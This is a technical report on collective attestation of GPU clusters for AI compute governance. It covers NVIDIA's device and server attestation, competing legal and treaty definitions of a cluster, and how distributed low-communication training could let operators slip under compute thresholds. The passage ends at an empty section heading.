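# Collective attestation of GPU clusters and the links between their chips

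## GPU clusters, attestation and the claims to be proved

A GPU cluster is a group of AI accelerators, often many thousands, connected by a fast network so they can share one computation. An accelerator is a chip built for AI work, such as an NVIDIA data-center GPU or a Google TPU. Attestation lets such a chip prove facts about itself to someone who cannot inspect it. The chip uses a key held in its hardware to sign a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, called an attestation report, and the other party checks the signature. Collective attestation does the same for many devices and produces one checkable result about all of them.

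The operator runs the cluster and wants or has to prove something about it, and the verifier checks the evidence. Most attestation products serve verifiers who are cloud customers and want to know that the machine holding their data is genuine. A regulator or a treaty partner can also be a verifier, but wants to know how many accelerators the operator has working together and which of them have fast links to each other. Both limit how large a model the operator can train, and how quickly.

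### How a large cluster is built

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a good rack to examine because operators are already installing it. NVIDIA lists it as in full production, and *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Most of the details below come from *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* by Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, so the speeds are the manufacturer's peak figures.

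Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU sit on a single board. Two of these boards, with four network cards, make up a compute tray, which is what most people would call a server. A rack holds 18 compute trays, which gives 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It also holds nine switch trays, which contain no GPUs and only pass traffic between the GPUs in the compute trays. A rack of the previous generation, Blackwell, also has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*.

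Each Rubin switch tray contains four switch chips, so the rack's nine trays hold 36. Descriptions of these racks use "switch" for both the tray and the chip, so a verifier who wants evidence from every switch has to know whether that means nine trays or 36 chips.

Two separate networks connect the GPUs. The scale-up network, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, connects the GPUs inside the rack. Any GPU can reach any of the other 71 through a single switch chip, and software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. The slower scale-out network, either Ethernet or InfiniBand, connects the racks to each other.

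| Connection | What it joins | Rubin, GB/s | Blackwell, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink-C2C | CPU and GPU on one board | 1,800 | 900 |
| PCIe | GPU and other devices in the server | 256 | 256 |
| NVLink (scale-up) | GPUs in one rack | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Ethernet or InfiniBand (scale-out) | GPUs in different racks | 400 | 200 |

All the speeds in the table add both directions together. Vendors usually quote NVLink speeds in bytes per second for both directions combined, but scale-out network speeds in bits per second for one direction. Aubrey's scale-out figure for Rubin is 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, which is 200 gigabytes per second each way, or 400 in total. A Rubin GPU can therefore exchange data with its own rack nine times as fast as with the rest of the cluster, the same ratio as for Blackwell.

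### The example cluster

The example cluster is imaginary. It consists of 256 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and serves for all worked numbers.

| Component | Per rack | In 256 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 18,432 |
| CPUs | 36 | 9,216 |
| NVLink switch chips | 36 | 9,216 |
| Scale-out network cards | 72 | 18,432 |
| Compute trays (servers) | 18 | 4,608 |

The scale-out network has its own switches, and their number depends on the layout. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch chip carries 102.4 terabits per second, so 18,432 GPUs at 1.6 terabits per second each would fill 288 of these chips if every port connected to a GPU. A real network needs more, because the switches must also connect to each other.

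The example cluster's size is realistic for serious work. NVIDIA projects that 16,000 Rubin GPUs could train a ten-trillion-parameter model in a month. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a planned Japanese site with 27,500 GPUs in 382 racks of this type. Much larger clusters exist or are on the way. *Meta Prometheus* (Schilling) lists a million GPUs for Meta's Prometheus, more than fifty times as many as in the example.

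### How one device attests

NVIDIA publishes little about the inner workings of its attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together for the H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, by instrumenting drivers, intercepting messages and reading patents. With the random challenge added, it goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
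2. When the GPU starts, boot code that nobody can change runs first and checks the next piece of firmware. The chip measures its firmware, which means that it computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the code. It then mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Changing that firmware would therefore change the key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
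3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the device's identity up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It throws away the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It checks every signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
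4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the chip has to sign it along with the rest. This stops an operator from replaying an old report, say from a chip that has since left the building. Switches can answer such requests too: NVIDIA's documentation for switch trays includes a nonce in the request for signed measurements.
5. The chip returns its attestation report, signed with the attestation key. On the H100 it has 64 measurement records, plus a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
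6. The verifier checks the signature, fetches NVIDIA's signed list of permitted values for those versions, and compares the measurements one by one. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A verifier can use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares the evidence with the reference values and, as NVIDIA describes it, returns a signed token with the result. This is convenient for a cloud customer, but a government checking on a rival may be less willing to rely on an American company for both the root certificate and the check of the evidence. Vera Rubin also allows attestation with no outside connection, so the verifier doesn't need NVIDIA's service, though the certificates still depend on NVIDIA's root.

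Something has to depend on the result of a check, whoever performs it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes this point and also warns that a single false alarm can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, in machines that need almost every component to work.

A more basic worry about using this process to check compliance with rules on AI is that NVIDIA designed it to protect a customer's data from an untrusted host. Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. That exclusion is reasonable when the attacker is a rogue administrator, but much less so when the suspect is the operator, who owns the chips and can keep them in a laboratory indefinitely.

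### Why reports on single chips are not enough

Even if every chip is sound and every key is safe, an operator could understate a training run by leaving out the records of some GPUs. Suppose a rule requires operators to declare any run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. NVIDIA gives a peak training speed of 35 × 10^15 operations per second for a Rubin GPU. At that speed, which no real run sustains, the example cluster would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 60 hours. An operator who hands over validly signed records for only half of the GPUs would declare 0.7 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold.

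*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for cluster-level evidence mainly on the grounds that measurements of a training run are complete only if the verifier knows how the operator configured the cluster and which devices it included. Otherwise the operator can report selectively. Better meters on each chip do not help, because the operator can still leave some chips out of the report.

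No component is well placed to fill the gap. A server's CPU has information only about the devices and network interfaces in its own server, and network cards and switches have information only about what plugs directly into them. Management software collects information about the whole cluster, but the operator controls it, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could mandate it without creating easy ways to tamper with it. The verifier therefore has to combine many local views. As a possible solution, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accelerators encrypt everything they send to other devices, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys can limit how many chips join the cluster.

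The same authors worry about clusters that are declared separate but are actually connected. A few compromised devices could link two such clusters and carry training updates between them, which would take far less effort than compromising every chip. Even when two clusters really are separate, a verifier would also want evidence that no links connect them.

O'Gara and colleagues concede that better methods for training across distant sites would weaken cluster-level checks most, since it would become difficult to say how large the effective cluster is. If training no longer needed fast links, a check on those links would establish less about a training run. A single-chip report would not solve this problem, because it would also miss the distant site.

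### What has moved since 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) lists verifying which chips form one cluster as an open problem. It singles out attestation for disaggregated machines, whose parts sit in separate boxes on a network, and for heterogeneous devices, which combine several kinds of chip in one system.

Mixed systems have seen the most progress. Intel's attestation service accepts combined evidence from a CPU and its GPUs, and can take several GPUs in a batch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs, a feature that O'Gara and colleagues had considered likely in future chips. With Vera Rubin, NVIDIA extends the protected environment to the whole rack, and Aubrey lists CPUs, GPUs and network cards among the parts a customer can check.

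NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that keeps an inventory of GPUs across data centers and verifies the integrity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs daily or on demand. It falls short of collective attestation because the operator installs the software agent on each machine, and machines without the agent do not appear in the inventory. NVIDIA describes no test of whether the inventory is complete. The service is adequate for an operator who wants to find its own faulty GPUs, but it again allows the operator to report selectively to a regulator.

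NVIDIA's engineers still describe attesting even a single rack as a challenge. In a talk abstract from June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026) list among the challenges attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Another is binding separate components together so that an attacker cannot swap one for another or relay answers from a device elsewhere. They also mention a multi-node solution, but it is meant for confidential computing, which protects a workload and does not count the operator's chips.

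Attestation is even further from ready for use in governance. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, called the existing tools a patchwork and argued that covering a whole data center would take both new protocols and precise standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes attestation of AI workloads as requiring research and development. The open problem that Reuel and colleagues described two years earlier is now smaller for a single rack, but it looks much the same across hundreds of racks when the verifier does not trust the operator.

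### Four claims

An operator may have to prove any of four things about a cluster:

1. These devices belong to it.
2. It contains at least N accelerators.
3. It contains at most N accelerators.
4. These pairs of accelerators share fast links.

Signatures directly support the claim that an operator has access to at least N genuine accelerators. If 18,432 different keys, each certified by the manufacturer, sign the same fresh challenge, the operator has access to at least 18,432 genuine accelerators, provided that each chip has only one identity and no key has leaked. The operator cannot inflate the count with imitation chips, because they have no certified keys.

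Proving that a device belongs to the cluster takes more than a valid signature. The operator supplies a membership list, its declared list of the devices in the cluster at a given time, and valid signatures show that each listed device is real and reachable, but not where it is. A chip in another building could answer a forwarded challenge, so the verifier also needs evidence of place or connection, such as a tight time limit on answers or a proven link to a device whose location it has already established. It also needs a definition of "cluster", and laws and treaty proposals do not agree on one. Until the verifier has settled membership, a claim of "at least N" devices describes what the operator can reach and is only weak evidence of what is in one cluster.

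Signatures cannot prove that a cluster contains "at most N" accelerators, because an undeclared accelerator, missing from the membership list, can take part in the work without signing anything. The verifier receives the same reports with or without it, so the evidence has to come from outside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare the site's power draw with what the declared chips should use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds network taps and random checks on who holds which chips, from manufacture to destruction. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between the data center and the outside world instead of counting chips, with the aim of showing that no undeclared workload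 ran.

Power measurements can reveal a hidden hall of racks much more easily than a single undeclared rack. James gives 140 megawatts for the Japanese site, or about 5 kilowatts per GPU with everything else included. At that rate, the example cluster would draw roughly 94 megawatts, and one undeclared rack would add 0.37 megawatts, or 0.4 percent. Aubrey describes megawatt-scale swings in the power that large training runs draw, so a momentary reading would not reveal the extra rack. Averaging over days smooths out the swings, but the verifier then has to predict the declared chips' consumption with an error well below 0.4 percent.

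The example cluster has 169,860,096 pairs of chips, of which 654,336 (about 0.4 percent) lie within a single rack and should be connected by NVLink. A link proof is evidence that two named devices share a link of a stated speed. It requires information from both ends or from the switch chips between them, because the firmware measurements in a chip's report do not identify the device at the other end of its cable. The link map, the full list of links that the operator claims, should show NVLink between every pair within a rack and between no pair in different racks.

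## Deciding what counts as one cluster

A membership list and a link map are of little use until someone has decided where the cluster ends. Microsoft has linked two AI sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, that are roughly 700 miles apart, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that they operate as a unified system. If Microsoft were asked how many accelerators are in "the cluster", it could honestly count those in one building, those at both sites, or only those working on a particular model that day, and the attestation reports would be valid in every case.

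Laws and proposals could use any of six criteria to define a cluster. Shared location, link speed, common ownership and participation in one training run can each determine which accelerators belong to it. Total computing capacity and total memory only determine whether the cluster is large enough to matter.

| Criterion | What the verifier has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared building | Where each accelerator is | One training run can span several buildings |
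| Link speed | Cables, switches and their settings | Some training methods need only slow links |
| Common ownership | Purchase and rental records | A customer can rent from several owners |
| One training run | What each accelerator computed | It is often unclear where a run begins and ends |
| Total capacity | Number and type of accelerators | The result depends on the number format |
| Total memory | Number and type of accelerators | It catches some chips much earlier than others |

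### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), directed the US Commerce Department to require owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster meant machines in a single data center, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Without that word, few large clusters would qualify, because most of their machines connect to each other only through switches.

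How many accelerators it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and NVIDIA lists very different training speeds for a Rubin GPU at 4, 8 and 16 bits.

| Format | Peak operations per second, one Rubin GPU | GPUs needed for 10^20 | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 2,858 | 40 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,715 | 80 |
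| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 348 |

The order doesn't name a format, but "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest one, which would put the threshold at 40 racks. The example cluster, with 256 racks, is at more than six times the threshold when measured in 4-bit, but below it in 16-bit. An operator using H100s, whose fastest floating-point format is 8-bit, would have needed about 50,500 chips to reach the threshold, about 17 times as many as a cluster needs now.

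The Commerce Department proposed its own definition in the Federal Register (2024). It counted one multiply-and-add as two operations and excluded sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and inflates advertised speeds. It also raised the required link speed to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the cluster be in a single data center.

Dropping that requirement probably matters most. Suppose the operator of the example cluster spread its racks over seven data centers, with at most 37 racks in each. Each data center would have a capacity of at most 9.3 × 10^19 operations per second, so the operator would have nothing to report under the 2023 text, however fast the fiber between them. Under the 2024 text, the seven could count as one cluster if the fiber qualifies as "data center networking". The proposal is also unclear about whether 300 Gbit/s refers to one link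 or to all the links between two machines combined. The department never had to settle this, because the next administration revoked the order while the rule was still a proposal. By late January 2025, the Federal Register (2025) had published instructions for reviewing everything agencies had done under the order.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a much stricter definition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a set of chips falls under monitoring if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Since a revision in April 2026 it also falls under monitoring if it has more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. The chips count as one cluster if any of these is true:

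- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- The operator has networked them to perform workloads together.

The reasons for choosing 16 are practical. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to perform 10^24, above which it bans training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. MIRI's team expects that authorities could find a data center with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about one with 1,000, and thinks finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

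The next table shows the largest group of each type of chip that could stay unregistered, with capacity measured in 16-bit operations. Each limit applies separately, so the lower number is the maximum.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Allowed by the capacity limit | Allowed by the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | 186 GB | 7 | 6 |
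| Rubin | 288 GB | 3 | 4 |

Four Rubin GPUs (one compute tray) would therefore need to be registered. The memory limit makes a large difference for the A100, hardly any for Blackwell and none for Rubin, which reaches the capacity limit first.

Even three Rubin GPUs may be too many, because the draft also defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 8-bit and 16-bit, so the choice of format hardly matters for it. A Rubin GPU scores 64,000 in 16-bit but 140,000 in 8-bit or 4-bit, and at the higher score two of them exceed the limit. The stricter count fits MIRI's reasoning better, because its estimate of training times assumes 8-bit, in which two Rubin GPUs are slightly faster than 16 H100s. A treaty would have to specify which format counts, since the largest legal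 group is three Rubin GPUs if scored in 16-bit but only one if scored in 8-bit or 4-bit.

The draft would also require each country to submit a register of its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnects and any available serial numbers, which would amount to a list of the chips in each cluster and at least a rough map of the links between them. Collective attestation could help check such a register.

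### Training across several sites

Electricity is a major reason companies train across several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which would be hard to supply in one place. They say OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, though the distances between the sites are not public.

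Microsoft has been more open about its two Fairwater sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a general manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Light in fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover the 700 miles between the sites. That delay is short compared with a training step that takes seconds, and bandwidth is likely to be the tighter constraint.

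Converge Digest reports that each GPU has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the others in its site. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in one year to the network that connects its sites, but it doesn't appear to have published the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta. That bandwidth is almost certainly above 300 Gbit/s, since anything less would be slower than a single GPU's connection. A verifier would still need a measured or declared figure to apply a threshold.

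Some newer clusters also span several nearby buildings. According to heise's *Zettascale10*, Oracle's cluster of that name consists of several campuses within a two-kilometer radius in Abilene, Texas. Oracle planned the first version, with 800,000 GPUs, for the second half of 2026. Oracle sells it as one cluster, but heise says it is not a single data center, so the 2023 order's definition might have counted it as several.

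Kryś and colleagues call training at several distant sites "distributed" if one organization coordinates it. GPT-4.5's training was distributed in this sense. They reserve "decentralized" for training on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on several continents. Other writers mix the terms. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, for example, is mostly about large companies that link their own data centers.

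The difference matters for attestation because a distributed run has an operator who can supply a membership list for all the sites and account for anything missing. A fully decentralized run would have no such operator, and participants could join and leave while it continued. Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025, although some developers were aiming for it.

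### Training with little communication

Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model, each working on a different part of the data. Ordinarily, the copies exchange updates after every step, which requires fast links. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which computing a step takes 4 seconds and exchanging updates over the internet takes 60, so the chips spend 6.25 percent of their time computing.

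DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges much rarer. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023, and it works like this:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights.
2. Each copy trains by itself for H steps, on its own data.
3. Each copy works out how far its weights have moved and sends that change to the others.
4. A second optimizer applies the average of the changes to the shared weights, and all the copies start again from the result.

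With H = 500, the copies in the example compute for 2,000 seconds and communicate for 60, so utilization rises to 97 percent. INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

Later versions need even less from the network. Streaming DiLoCo sends parts of the model in turn while training continues, which avoids waiting and spreads out the traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets the copies run out of step and tolerates failed hardware and different kinds of chip in the same run. Compression also reduces the traffic. A full update for a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 810 GB. Sending it once takes over four minutes at the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s. Compressed by a factor of 150, it takes about seven minutes over a 100 Mbit/s home connection. MIRI had chosen 25 Gbit/s because almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and compression removes most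 of that margin.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, may weaken the link criterion further. According to Kryś and colleagues, it can easily take a thousand forward passes, which each generate a piece of text, for every backward pass, which computes changes to the weights. The machines that generate the attempts only have to send text and scores. Someone would have to decide whether those machines belong to the training cluster, even though they never compute an update and may have no fast link to the machines that do.

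Low-communication training has been tried on fairly large models, but not publicly at the frontier. As of May 2026, the largest published run using a DiLoCo-family method was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. That is about half the compute that the draft treaty would ban and a two-hundredth of the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. In Transformer's article, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI called frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible. Covenant-72B shows that training over the internet works at a larger scale than INTELLECT-1, but not whether it would work with 200 times as much compute.

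### How many small nodes an evader would need

Rahman (2026) used a simulator to try to answer this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Rahman works at MIRI, so the paper is partly an attempt to find weaknesses in MIRI's own treaty. Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who splits a banned training run over many nodes, each with no more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The nodes communicate over ordinary internet connections, with 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the authorities are actively searching for them.

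The developer's run can last up to 740 days. That limit comes from a model in which a run that takes too long falls behind a later one with better hardware, better software and more money. At current rates of progress the limit would be about four and a half months, but Rahman assumes that the treaty slows progress, which extends it to 740 days.

The simulator first calculates how many operations the nodes perform, then multiplies by an efficiency factor η to find how large a run in a single cluster would be worth the same:

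η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from synchronizing rarely. Rahman models it as 1 − α log₁₀(H), with α around 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters, so 50 steps between exchanges cost about 9 percent.
- η_comp is the loss from compression, only 1 percent at the default setting.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
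- η_act applies only when several nodes share one copy of the model and have to pass compressed intermediate results to each other.

The last factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small nodes, which may force an evader to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. The resulting model is then worse than one trained efficiently with the same number of operations.

| Target (operations) | Nodes | Total chips | Hardware cost | Worth after quality adjustment |
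|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 of 16 H100s | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 of 16 GH200s | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 of 50 A100s | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 of 16 H100s | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

In the second row, the 34 nodes perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. With η at 0.37, this is equivalent to 10^25 operations in a single cluster, so distributed training at this size takes about three times as many operations. Overtraining reduces the single-cluster equivalent further, to 6.4 × 10^24.

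The first row is less alarming than it looks, because MIRI had already accepted that one node could reach 10^24 operations in two years. The second is more worrying, since 34 nodes are few enough for a small organization to run. The case for evasion is weaker for the largest run, where the evader spends $3.8 billion to get a model worth about a fifth of the nominal 10^26 operations. Rahman argues that the quality adjustment is too harsh, since developers often overtrain on purpose to make a model cheaper to use. That is a fair point for modest overtraining, but the run in the last row uses 51 times the efficient amount of data for its model's size.

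The figures for the larger runs are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator applies them to models up to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B lends the extrapolation some support. It spent 94.5 percent of its time computing and compressed its updates 146 times with negligible loss, far more than the simulator's original setting of 16 times. However, the simulator assumes that the evader has unlimited fresh training data and can keep the operation secret for two years. Rahman finds that six months would still be enough to exceed the thresholds, though with worse models.

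The results explain the memory rule. Fifty A100s have less computing capacity than 16 H100s but 4,000 GB of memory, so each node could hold a much larger model and avoid some of the loss from overtraining. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 GB cuts the largest model that fits in an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader then needs about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a run of 10^25 operations by roughly 50 percent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, reported that the cost nearly doubles.

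The rule has no effect on the first and last rows, whose nodes have exactly 1,280 GB, so the cheapest way to get around the treaty's own ban costs the same as before. Rahman claims only that the rule makes evasion larger and easier to detect, not that it prevents it. More nodes mean more purchases, more buildings and more technicians who might report the operation. Rahman also relies on a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary intelligence work. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of its nodes, so inspectors would have to visit suspected sites at the same time.

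### Attesting the site or the job

The draft treaty already covers small nodes that train together, since it counts any chips that an operator has networked to perform workloads together as one cluster. But an inspector who finds one node may be unable to prove that it works with others. A verifier can approach this problem in two ways.

One way to handle a cluster that spans several sites is to attest each site separately and then join the results. The operator supplies a membership list and a link map for each site and declares every link that leaves it, with its bandwidth and the site at the other end. The verifier then treats sites with a fast enough link between them as one cluster. If the example cluster were split equally between two sites, the operator would supply two lists of 9,216 accelerators and declare one link, which together would support a claim about all 18,432.

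Defining a cluster by the building that houses it suits claims about the number of chips and the links between them. A building stays where it is, inspectors can visit it, and its power consumption provides an independent check. The definition also works when the accelerators are idle. But if a cluster spans two sites and the operator leaves out the link between them, the verifier gets valid results for two smaller clusters and no sign that they belong together.

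A low threshold for links between sites makes omission harder to excuse, but large data centers routinely have internet connections above 25 Gbit/s. If every chain of such links counted, most of the world's data centers would form one cluster. This is acceptable for the draft treaty's purpose, which is only to determine whether a cluster is above a small threshold, since large data centers are above it anyway. It doesn't work for determining how many accelerators a cluster contains. For that, the verifier would probably have to count only dedicated links and accept that training over the ordinary internet can escape the definition.

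The other approach is to attest the training job. Each accelerator would sign a record of the job it worked on and the number of operations it performed, and the verifier would add up all the records for the same job, wherever the accelerators were. This fits rules about training more closely, because a limit such as 10^26 operations applies to a model, not a building. It would also cover a job split between two sites with only a slow link between them.

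Current attestation reports describe a chip's firmware and settings, though, and contain no such record. A single job is also hard to define. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), training has changed from one job into several kinds of work, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and the company moves this work between sites as capacity becomes available. An operator could also give two halves of a run different names and still average their weights every half hour. To counter this, a verifier could require each record to include a fingerprint of every set of weights that the job started from or took in later. Two jobs that kept exchanging weights would then show up as one, if the software that wrote the records was trustworthy.

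Job records also leave accelerators out of a declared training run's total if they are idle or doing unrelated work, although the operator could add them to the next run tomorrow. A treaty partner worried about a sudden breakout would want to count them.

Ownership can fill part of the gap. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train frontier models, even across several locations, so a government could follow their purchases. Draft US chip export controls didn't rely on clusters at all and would have capped the total processing performance that many countries could import, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*. Such totals show how much computing power an owner or country has, but not which accelerators can work together. They also miss a customer who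 rents from several cloud companies and splits one run between them. Kryś and colleagues think such splitting would be difficult to detect unless the companies share information.

The executive order and the draft treaty each set one threshold for training runs and another for clusters. Using both units seems right for attestation too. The site is the better one to start with, because existing chips can prove their identity there and because a claim about fast links needs a fixed set of devices. Job records could come later, for rules that limit training operations. Until they exist, a verifier who has checked two sites and found no declared link between them can say how many accelerators responded at each, but can't rule out that the two sites are training the same model.

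## Attesting a single server or rack with current products

NVIDIA already offers collective attestation for a single server. Its Protected PCIe (PPCIE) verifier checks the eight GPUs in a Hopper (H100-generation) server, the four NVSwitch chips between them, and how they connect. It is meant for a tenant who rents the whole server and works in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's owner cannot read or alter.

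### The check on an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives 16 steps for the check, which amount to these:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and the switches.
2. It confirms that the settings of each GPU and each switch allow confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from every GPU. The tenant decides whether to verify these locally or through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. If the GPUs pass, the tool collects and verifies reports from the switches in the same way.
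5. If the switches pass too, it runs a topology check, to make sure that the devices connect to each other in the expected configuration.
6. It sets the GPUs to a "ready" state and shows the tenant the results.

In confidential mode, GPUs run programs only after attestation has succeeded, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). But setting a GPU's ready state requires only administrator rights, so an operator running its own workloads could presumably skip the check.

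The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* finds eight GPUs and four switches. It uses one nonce for all the GPUs and another for all the switches, then prints a result for each of five stages: two sets of pre-checks, two rounds of attestation and a topology check. The pass criteria come with the tool, and the user cannot configure them.

Text on the operator's screen is not proof to an outsider, because the operator could print anything. But the tool also accepts evidence collected earlier. A command in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* takes a file of GPU evidence, a file of switch evidence and a nonce. An outside verifier could therefore choose the nonce, have the operator collect the evidence, and check the files on its own computer. Using one nonce for both files would also show that the GPUs and switches had responded to the same challenge.

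### What the topology check compares

NVIDIA's open-source verifier reads a list of switch identifiers from the block of data that accompanies a GPU's firmware measurements. NVIDIA calls these identifiers PDIs, short for "physical data interface".

After verifying a report, the software produces a list of claims, which are the facts it has extracted or checked. A GPU's claims can include the PDIs of the switches it connects to, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. A switch's claims can include its own PDI and those of the GPUs that connect to it, according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*.

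NVIDIA's documentation doesn't spell out the rule for comparing these lists, but it is fairly easy to see how a comparison could work. Imagine a smaller server with two GPUs and two switches, where each GPU connects to both switches:

| Report from | Its own PDI | PDIs of the devices it connects to |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | Not included | A, B |
| GPU 2 | Not included | A, B |
| Switch 1 | A | P, Q |
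| Switch 2 | B | P, Q |

The evidence is consistent. The two GPUs list the same switches, A and B, and the switches' own PDIs match. Both switches list the same two GPU interfaces, P and Q, and two GPUs have signed reports.

If the operator submits a report from a switch in another server instead of the one from switch 2, the comparison fails, because that switch's PDI is C and both GPUs still list B. A report from a GPU in another server would also fail, because it would list that server's switches.

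The operator also can't hide GPU 2 by leaving it out altogether, because both switches still list two GPU interfaces and only one GPU has signed. This is the most useful case for a regulator, because selective reporting was the main weakness of single-chip attestation.

In a Hopper server, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches. That makes 32 GPU-to-switch connections, and the devices at both ends can report each one. The verifier also knows in advance how many devices to expect, since Protected PCIe supports only servers with eight GPUs and four switches.

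The documented fields are still not enough to build a link map, which has to name the device at each end of a link. A GPU's claims don't include its own PDI, so a verifier can't tell whether GPU 1 is P or Q. For a whole server, though, it is enough to count the interfaces and confirm that the reports came from eight different keys. None of the fields gives a link's speed, and all of them are optional.

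### Encrypting the links between GPUs

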